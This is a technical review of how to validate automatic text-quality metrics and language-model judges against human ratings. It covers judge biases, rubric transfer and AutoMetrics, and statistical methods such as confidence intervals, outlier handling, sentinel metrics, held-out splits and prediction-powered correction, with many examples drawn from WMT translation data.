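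The clearest advantage of language models as judges is that they can attempt almost any task from a written description. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate the toxicity of sentences from 1 to 7. With a minimal prompt and no examples, the models' average scores were typically within 0.21 points of people's. Two widely used classifiers, both trained on human labels, were too low by 0.82 and 1.03 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers, because they estimate the probability that a text is toxic, which the study rescaled to the 1-to-7 range.

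The choice of scale affected the judges too. Changing only the scale, for example by using −3 to 3 instead of 1 to 7, moved a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points when scores were converted to the same range. The model GLM-5.3 agreed best with people in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth of ten in two others. Averaging the scores of three judges based on different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by about 35%.

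Judges can also be better at ranking systems than at rating single outputs, as GPT-4.1 was at WMT 2025. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97, but their kappas on single items were only 0.53 to 0.64. These figures measure agreement among the judges, though, and the judges could share the same mistakes.

### Do optimised prompts and rubrics transfer?

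Kleinkop and colleagues studied what happens when the material changes after a judge's prompt has been written. They had judges score a stream of 500 turns from online shopping conversations and changed the distribution of human scores partway through. Optimising the prompt again could restore agreement with people, but the best optimisation method and the best time to run it differed between the two judges tested, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. The study also had human ratings for every turn, which a deployed system would not have.

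Other studies keep the rubrics and change the judge. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) fitted a bank of rubrics using one model and then gave it to four other models. Across all five judges, average accuracy on a benchmark of paired answers was 80.6% with the bank and 57.4% without rubrics. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for a small judge. These rubrics raised the judge's average accuracy from 26.2% to 46.0% on RewardBench 2 and from 36.6% to 44.4% on JudgeBench. They also helped judges that were not used in the training.

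These results show that good criteria can help several judges, but they aren't direct evidence that a rubric fitted to summaries, for example, would help with dialogue. A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), this sometimes happened when a model wrote the rubrics without seeing any sample answers. A more elaborate procedure for refining the rubrics consistently improved accuracy.

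*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes the rubric in advance, requires the judge to cite evidence, and aligns its scores with the human scale. Agreement improved in most, but not all, combinations of dataset and model.

### AutoMetrics

Developers with a new task often have a few ratings, such as users' thumbs up or down, but don't know which criteria explain them. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe a way to find such criteria and combine them into a metric. It has three main steps:

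- **Generate.** A language model reads the task description and some rated outputs, and proposes criteria. By default, the program creates 17 judges: ten that each apply a single criterion, five with detailed rubrics, one with examples in its prompt and one with an optimised prompt.
- **Retrieve.** The program adds these judges to a bank of 48 existing metrics, each with a written description. A search program and a language model select the 30 most relevant candidates.
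- **Regress.** The program scores the rated outputs with all 30 candidates, keeps the five with the largest weights and fits the weights again. It then removes any generated judge whose weight is negative.

The weights come from partial least squares. With standardised metric scores X and human ratings y, the program finds the weights w that maximise

cov(Xw, y)², subject to Σwᵢ² = 1.

The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. For example, two metrics with correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 get weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Ordinary regression would also account for overlap between the metrics, but it can't do this reliably with 30 metrics and a few dozen ratings.

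Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. The bank contained metrics designed for the first two tasks in the table but none for the other three. The figures are Kendall correlations with human ratings, using two language models as judges. The plain judge received the instructions written for the human raters.

| Task | Best existing metric | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
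|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code edits | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics beat the plain judge on every task, and the gains were larger on the three unfamiliar tasks. Ryan and colleagues report a maximum improvement of 33.4%, but the figures for product descriptions work out to 40% with Qwen3-32B and over 100% with GPT-4o-mini. On code edits, the best existing metric did almost as well as AutoMetrics.

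Generating new criteria seems to matter most on unfamiliar tasks. MetaMetrics, which only combines existing metrics, had correlations of −0.214 on product descriptions and −0.119 on travel plans. But the improvement doesn't always come from fitting to ratings. DnA-Eval has a language model choose three criteria and their weights without using any ratings. With Qwen3-32B, it reached 0.353 on travel plans, close to the 0.365 of AutoMetrics.

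AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini also failed on travel plans, where only 37 rated plans were available for fitting. In a sample that small, a useless metric's correlation with the ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the strongest of 30 independent useless metrics would typically reach nearly 0.4 by chance. In development tests with Qwen3-32B, generated judges alone reached 0.433 on this task, but adding the existing metrics lowered the result to 0.329.

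Ryan and colleagues varied the number of ratings on three of the tasks and found that performance levelled off at about 80. AutoMetrics by default uses only generated judges when there are fewer ratings than that.

For each task, the ratings used for fitting and testing came from the same collection. The "out-of-distribution" tasks were new to the bank of metrics, but the final metric for each was still fitted to ratings from that task. The results show that AutoMetrics can often build a useful metric for a new task from a few ratings, but not that the metric would still work with different users or a newer system. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics produced with one language model did worse when run with another, and recommend repeating the optimisation when the model changes. The cross-judge studies above don't rule out a similar loss, because they compared their rubrics with generic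 rubrics or none, not with rubrics fitted to each new judge.

In a further experiment, optimising an airline assistant with a metric from AutoMetrics raised its success rate on 25 test tasks from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when it was optimised on the true success signal. The difference between 72% and 68% is within the margin of error, and the experiment is too small to rule out the over-optimisation seen with reward models.

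### Position, length and self-preference

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also the most consistent judge when the same comparison was repeated, with a reliability of 0.992. Repeating a comparison in the same order therefore won't reveal position bias. Using both orders cancels the overall advantage of one position but requires twice as many judgements.

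Earlier research found that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues report that this bias has almost disappeared. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly small, because with 2,391 comparisons, verdicts unrelated to length would often produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance. The way the study calculated the correlation may therefore have hidden some of the effect. The study also used only one prompt.

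The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked all the answers. Every model favoured its own, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favoured themselves, while 9 favoured other models and 3 showed no clear bias.

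Part of the disagreement comes from how studies separate bias from ordinary mistakes. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may accept its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging, without favouring its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compared how judges treated their own answers with how they treated answers from similarly capable models. This comparison removed nearly all the apparent self-preference on one maths benchmark, but a clear preference remained on a general knowledge test. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality.

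Whatever its cause, a consistent error in one system's favour matters when comparing systems, because averaging won't remove it. Using judges from other model families is a useful check. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 51.2% and 55.2% with judges from two other families, so there was no sign of favouritism in that case.

### How often do researchers check their judges?

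Yang and colleagues found that 46% of the text-generation papers they analysed from 2025 used a language-model judge, while 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used a judge, 254 (37.4%) explicitly compared it with human ratings. A language model extracted these counts, and in a sample, its labels for whether a paper made this comparison matched those of human annotators 88.9% of the time.

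Of the 3,334 papers Yang and colleagues examined, fewer than 8% validated a judge, but most didn't use one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this percentage as the share of studies using a judge that validated it, so their figure is too low.

Even a validated judge may not have been checked on the quality it is used to measure. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues examined by hand, judges' median correlations with human ratings were moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Another 179 papers used both a judge and human evaluation but did not report a comparison. About three quarters of these measured at least one quality both ways, so many of the judges could probably have been checked against existing human ratings.

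## How can a metric be validated for a new use?

Researchers who check a metric or judge against human ratings often report a single correlation, which proves less than it seems to. Suppose a developer averages the human ratings and the metric scores for each of 10 systems and finds a Pearson correlation of 0.8. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval for this figure by converting r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

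which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n systems. Here z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84. Converting back gives an interval for r of 0.34 to 0.95. The metric could be nearly perfect or not much use.

Rating more sentences makes each system's average more precise, but the sample size for the correlation is still the number of systems. If 20 systems had given the same correlation, the confidence interval would run from 0.55 to 0.92. With 100 systems, which few developers have, it would run from 0.72 to 0.86.

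*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) gives an extreme example from WMT's 2019 data. For German–English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with human ratings on the systems that raters ranked second to fifth. On the top four, which include three of the same systems, the correlation was −1.

Four systems of similar quality are too few to give a stable correlation, whether the systems are good or bad. WMT's organisers had noticed that, for some language pairs, metrics' correlations with human judgements fell to around zero or below as they removed the weaker systems until only four remained. But when Mathur and colleagues kept the number of systems fixed and moved from the worst group to the best, they found no consistent trend, so the fall is not evidence that metrics fail on good systems.

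### Outliers and wide ranges of quality

One very bad system can produce a high correlation by itself. In this invented example, the metric is useless for ranking the first five systems.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 80 | 78 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 30 |
| Metric score | 61 | 63 | 62 | 60 | 64 | 20 |

Pearson's correlation is −0.26 for systems A to E and 0.99 for all six.

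We can't reliably find such a system by counting standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier itself increases the standard deviation. System F is only 2.0 standard deviations below the mean, which is about as far as any one of six values can be. Mathur and colleagues use medians instead. For human scores s, they compute

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

and treat a system as an outlier if its score is more than 2.5 MADs from the median. In the example, the median is 75.5 and the MAD is 3.0, so F is about 15 MADs below the median.

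The next table shows the effect of removing the outliers from three language pairs. YiSi-2 compares the output with the source text and uses no reference.

| Metric | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | English–Kazakh, all 11 systems | Without 2 outliers | Gujarati–English, all 11 systems | Without 1 outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
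| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

For English–German, YiSi-2's correlation came entirely from the outliers, which made it seem nearly as good as the other metrics. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, so removing it raised their correlations. Anyone who might have to score a similar system needs to know about that mistake, so it is best to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

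A wide range of quality has a similar effect even without outliers. If true quality has a standard deviation of σ_q and the metric's random error has a standard deviation of σ_e, then

r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

If a metric has an error of 10 points, its correlation with quality (r) is 0.89 when quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.45 when it is 5, and 0.29 when it is 3. The metric is equally accurate in all three cases. Validating it on a mixture of good and terrible outputs will therefore give a high correlation, but that figure doesn't apply to choosing between two versions of one good system.

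Many current outputs are good, so this situation is common. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics could identify translations in which people had marked no errors. The metrics often scored translations too high or too low.

### Difficult texts and uninformed metrics

Segment-level correlations use far more data than system-level ones, but differences in how hard the texts are can inflate them. Suppose raters give two translations of an easy text 95 and 90, and two translations of a hard text 60 and 55. A metric that gives both translations of the easy text 90 and both translations of the hard text 50 has a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings, but its scores can't be used to pick the better translation of either text.

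In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) designed metrics called sentinels to expose this problem. They trained three neural networks on WMT's human ratings, showing one only the source text, one only the reference and one only the translation, so each lacked information needed to judge a translation. The source-only sentinel can learn, for example, that sentences with many names tend to get worse translations, but it can't evaluate any particular translation. If it does well in a test of metrics, the test is rewarding something other than the ability to evaluate translations.

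They added the sentinels to WMT's 2023 results for Chinese–English and ranked all the metrics by Pearson correlation, calculated in three ways. Metrics with statistically indistinguishable results share a rank. GEMBA-MQM is a prompted version of GPT-4.

| Metric | All translations pooled | Within each system | Within each source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET, ensemble | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 2 | 11 |
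| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 3 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| YiSi-1 | 13 | 16 | 6 |
| chrF | 21 | 22 | 8 |

The source-only sentinel beat COMET and GPT-4 except when the comparison was limited to translations of the same text. It had to come last there because it gives every translation of a text the same score. The first two columns also favour trained metrics in general, since these can learn the same clues about difficulty from the ratings. This supports Snover's 2009 suspicion about difficult segments.

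Some trained metrics seem to have learned such clues. The xCOMET ensemble correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with the human ratings (0.650). This comparison makes the metric look worse than it is, because human ratings contain random noise and the sentinel's scores don't, and because the two networks had similar designs and much of the same training data. But Perrella and colleagues also found that the ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to translations longer than 400 characters, even though raters considered many of these perfect or nearly so.

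Even when the translations being compared are of the same text, a metric can predict which one people prefer by reflecting which system is better overall, rather than the quality of the individual sentence. In 2009 Callison-Burch replaced each metric's score for a sentence with its score for the whole system that produced the sentence, and the metrics became much better at predicting which of two translations people preferred.

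The measure of agreement can also favour one kind of score. Perrella and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to GEMBA-MQM's GPT-4 scores, which can't make them more informative. Under tie-calibrated accuracy, the noisy version did significantly better than the original when raters gave few ties, because the noise broke up ties in the original scores. With no human ties, the noisy version would have come second and the original second to last. Choosing the tie threshold on separate data didn't fix this, because the ranking then depended on whether that data had a similar share of ties to the test data.

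Sentinels are therefore a useful check on the test as well as on the metric. When DiIanni and Deutsch compared four agreement measures on WMT's 2024 data, three ranked the source-only sentinel joint last, at 25th, but the fourth ranked it 13th. A developer with a new task can often use the length of the output or input instead of training a neural sentinel. If length predicts the ratings nearly as well as the metric does, the metric's correlation with them is weak evidence that it measures quality.

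### What decision should the metric support?

A metric that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another, so the developer should decide what the metric is for before collecting ratings.

| Decision | Outputs to compare | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two systems to release | Averages of systems with similar quality | How often raters prefer the system with the higher score, by size of the score difference |
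| Which of several candidates to keep | Outputs for the same input | Human rating of the chosen outputs, compared with outputs chosen without the metric |
| Which outputs an editor should check | Outputs for different inputs | Share of bad outputs found, and number of false alarms, at a threshold fixed in advance |
| How good a system is on average | All its outputs | Gap between the average metric score and the average human rating |

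For the third decision, a metric can legitimately use the difficulty of the text, since hard texts are more likely to need an editor. A predictor that uses only the source text is therefore a serious alternative, though it would miss a terrible translation of an easy text.

In the first decision, the developer may mistakenly accept a change that raters consider no better, or reject one that they consider a real improvement. Raising the threshold for the metric's gain makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. Mathur and colleagues compared metric differences with differences in human ratings across WMT's 2019 systems and concluded that no threshold worked well. Even with the leading metrics, a threshold that screened out false improvements was unrealistically high, and one low enough to keep the real improvements let through too many false ones.

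### Collecting the ratings

The ratings should cover the outputs that the metric will score, from current systems and in the right language and subject area. Dhar and colleagues list checking a metric on the target data among the remedies that earlier researchers proposed when agreement with human ratings varies between datasets. A random sample is best for most purposes. If bad outputs are rare, the developer can rate extra examples of them, but should keep these separate or give them less weight when calculating averages.

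Every system should process the same inputs. If one system gets easy texts and another gets hard ones, part of the difference between their ratings will come from the texts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* measured the effect of giving systems different inputs on six WMT datasets. The variance of the estimated difference between two systems rose by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset, so the developer would need proportionally more ratings for the same precision.

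It also helps to spread the ratings over many documents. Sentences from one document share a topic, a style and often the same repeated mistake. If the sample has m sentences per document and the correlation between sentences in the same document is c, then n ratings are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.2, 200 sentences from 20 documents are worth about 71 independent ratings, while 200 sentences from 100 documents are worth about 167.

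Two people should rate at least part of the sample, since noisy ratings limit the correlation any metric can reach. At WMT 2025, all annotators also rated a fixed set of translations. Lavie and colleagues report that this reveals unreliable annotators better than improvised attention checks.

### Holding out systems, documents and raters

A developer can use all the ratings to test an existing metric, but has to hold some out for testing if they also want to fit its parameters. A random split of the sentences isn't enough, because sentences from the same document can end up on both sides, and the metric can then score well by learning that this document was hard to translate. Similarly, if the same systems or raters appear on both sides, it can score well by learning patterns in a system's output or a rater's preferences.

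Suppose the sample has six systems that each translated 20 documents, giving 120 translations. The developer holds out two systems and six source documents.

| | 14 documents used for fitting | 6 held-out documents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 systems used for fitting | 56, for fitting | 24, to test new documents |
| 2 held-out systems | 28, to test new systems | 12, to test both |

The 12 translated documents in the last cell provide the strictest test. The other two test cells help explain a poor result. For example, if agreement is good on new documents but bad on new systems, the parameters probably depend on how the four original systems behave.

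The held-out documents should also be scored by raters who rated none of the documents used for fitting. This makes the test stricter, but a drop in agreement could then come from either the new documents or the new raters. Having both groups of raters score a few of the same documents would help separate these two effects.

Two held-out systems form only one pair, so this split can't test how well the metric ranks systems. The developer can repeat the procedure with different systems held out each time. The newest system is often the most useful one to hold out, because the metric will have to score systems that don't exist yet. Leaving out one of several similar systems is a weak test, as ADEM's failure on reversed sentences showed.

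### Is it worth retuning?

The held-out results mean little without a baseline. One baseline should be a metric that uses no human ratings, such as chrF for translation. If the metric being validated has adjustable parameters, another should be the same metric with its published parameter values. Meteor's agreement with raters changed little over a wide range of parameter values, so the published values may be hard to improve on with a few hundred ratings.

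A bootstrap over documents can show whether a gain is larger than its uncertainty. The developer draws documents at random from the held-out set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Both versions of the metric then score the new set, and the developer records the difference in agreement. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences gives an approximate confidence interval.

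Suppose the published parameters have a held-out correlation of 0.42 and the retuned ones 0.44. If the interval for the gain runs from −0.01 to 0.05, the data don't justify retuning, and keeping the published values also makes scores easier to compare with other people's. If it runs from 0.005 to 0.035, the retuned version is probably better for this use, though the gain may be too small to matter. Gains can be larger when a trained metric is used on unfamiliar text, as with COMET on biomedical translations.

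The test is fair only if the developer uses it once. Someone who tries ten versions of a metric on the held-out data and keeps the best will overestimate its agreement with human ratings, just as a system that keeps the best of ten candidates gets an inflated metric score. In their review, Dhar and colleagues found that repeated use of test sets was a recurring concern. Keeping a third set of ratings for the final version avoids the problem.

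### Correcting a metric's average with a few ratings

Even a well-validated metric can have a systematic error. Prediction-powered evaluation uses a small number of human ratings to estimate that error, then subtracts it from the metric's average score.

Suppose a metric's scores average 0.72 on 10,000 unrated outputs from one system. People rate another 200 outputs from the same system, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. On these 200, the metric averages 0.71 and the human ratings average 0.64. The metric is therefore about 0.07 too high, and the corrected estimate for the system is

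0.72 + (0.64 − 0.71) = 0.65.

We could have used the human average of 0.64 and ignored the metric. The correction is worthwhile because it can be more precise. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of their average is 0.30/√200 = 0.021. The corrected estimate has two sources of error, the metric's average and the average difference between human and metric. If the metric scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the differences have one of 0.20, the standard error is

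√(0.25²/10,000 + 0.20²/200) = 0.014.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 differences, so scoring more outputs with the metric would hardly reduce it. Reaching the same precision with human ratings alone would take about 436 ratings, so using the metric cuts the number needed by a little over half.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metric only | 0.72 | 0.715 to 0.725 |
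| 200 human ratings only | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Both combined | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.68 |

The metric-only interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the metric's bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* found the same problem with real translations. When it estimated the difference between two systems from GPT scores alone, the 95% intervals contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

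### When does a weak metric save nothing?

The simple correction can make the estimate less precise if the metric correlates weakly with human ratings. In the example, the standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.75. If the correlation were zero, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.39, and the standard error would rise to 0.028, which is worse than using the 200 human ratings alone. The correlation has to be a little over 0.4 before the metric helps.

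A weight λ solves this problem. The estimate becomes

human average + λ × (metric average on unrated outputs − metric average on rated outputs).

With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the metric. For L rated and U unrated outputs, the best weight is

λ = Cov(human, metric) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(metric)].

In the example it is 0.88, which gives almost the same estimate as before. With the best weight, the fraction of human ratings saved is

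U / (L + U) × r²,

where r is the correlation between human and metric scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves at most 25% of the ratings, 0.2 saves 4%, and 0.1 saves 1%. A metric with no correlation saves nothing, and neither does one with no unrated outputs to score. Because r is squared, even a metric with a negative correlation can save ratings, so a high saving doesn't mean that the metric can rank systems without human help.

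### Ranking metrics by the ratings they save

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, published in August 2026, uses this saving to evaluate metrics for the common task of deciding which of two systems is better. For each source text, it subtracts one system's human rating from the other's, then does the same with their metric scores. The squared correlation between these two differences is the fraction of ratings the metric saves when there are many unrated outputs. The paper averages this fraction over all pairs of systems.

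The table gives the average savings on six WMT datasets.

| Dataset | Best metric | COMET | YiSi-1 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 14.9% | 12.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
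| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

Even the best metrics reduce the number of ratings needed by only 9% to 19%. A 12% reduction would cut 300 hours of rating to 264. The reduction in the worked example was much larger because the example assumed a high correlation and estimated the quality of a single system. Metrics usually predict the difference between two translations of a text less accurately than the rating of each, probably in part because the difficulty of the text cancels out in the difference.

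A metric can have a high system-level correlation and still save few ratings. On the Japanese–English data, XLsim had the highest system-level Pearson correlation of 35 metrics, at 0.987, but ranked 19th in savings, at 5.6% of the ratings. BLEU had a correlation of 0.942 and saved 1.6%.

A metric's saving may not carry over to new data either. COMETKiwi had the largest saving of any metric for English–Chinese in 2023 (18.6%), but it saved only 2.5% for Czech–Ukrainian in 2024. The datasets end before 2025, when trained metrics lost their lead at WMT, so the ranking of metrics by savings may have changed since. A developer can calculate the saving on a new task from the rated sample alone.

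The paper checked the formula by repeatedly sampling from the full data and counting how many ratings each method needed to detect a difference between systems. Across metrics, the predicted savings correlated with the actual savings at 0.86 to 0.99. Ranking metrics by savings also separated them better than soft pairwise accuracy did. For English–German, ranking by savings found significant differences between 412 of 465 pairs of metrics, compared with 306 for soft pairwise accuracy.

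With very few ratings, the usual significance test becomes unreliable. In simulations with 20 rated texts and no real difference between the systems, the test gave false positives up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The test has to estimate the weight and several variances from the same 20 texts. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each text and recalculates the result, kept the false positive rate close to 5%.

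### Outputs unlike the rated sample

The correction is valid only if the rated outputs come from the same population as the unrated ones. The 200 ratings in the example show that the metric is about 0.07 too high for one system on one mixture of texts, but the error may be different for another system.

Suppose the developer changes the system so that it generates several candidates and keeps the one the metric scores highest. This favours outputs that the metric overrates, so the old correction may now be too small. If the metric's average rises from 0.72 to 0.80, applying the old correction gives 0.73, which looks like a large improvement over 0.65. But if the metric is now 0.15 too high, the true average is still 0.65. The developer could find this out only by collecting new ratings of the changed system's outputs.

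The choice of which outputs to rate matters for the same reason. At WMT 2025, annotators rated translations of only the source texts whose translations differed most. This is an efficient way to compare systems, but a correction estimated on those texts might be wrong for the rest. If the mixture of texts changes in a known way, the developer can estimate a separate correction for each kind of text and combine them in the new proportions, provided there are enough ratings of every kind.

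The confidence interval also leaves out some uncertainty about the raters. The method treats their average rating as the truth and accounts for which outputs were rated but not for who rated them. If all the raters prefer literal translations, the corrected estimate will also favour them.
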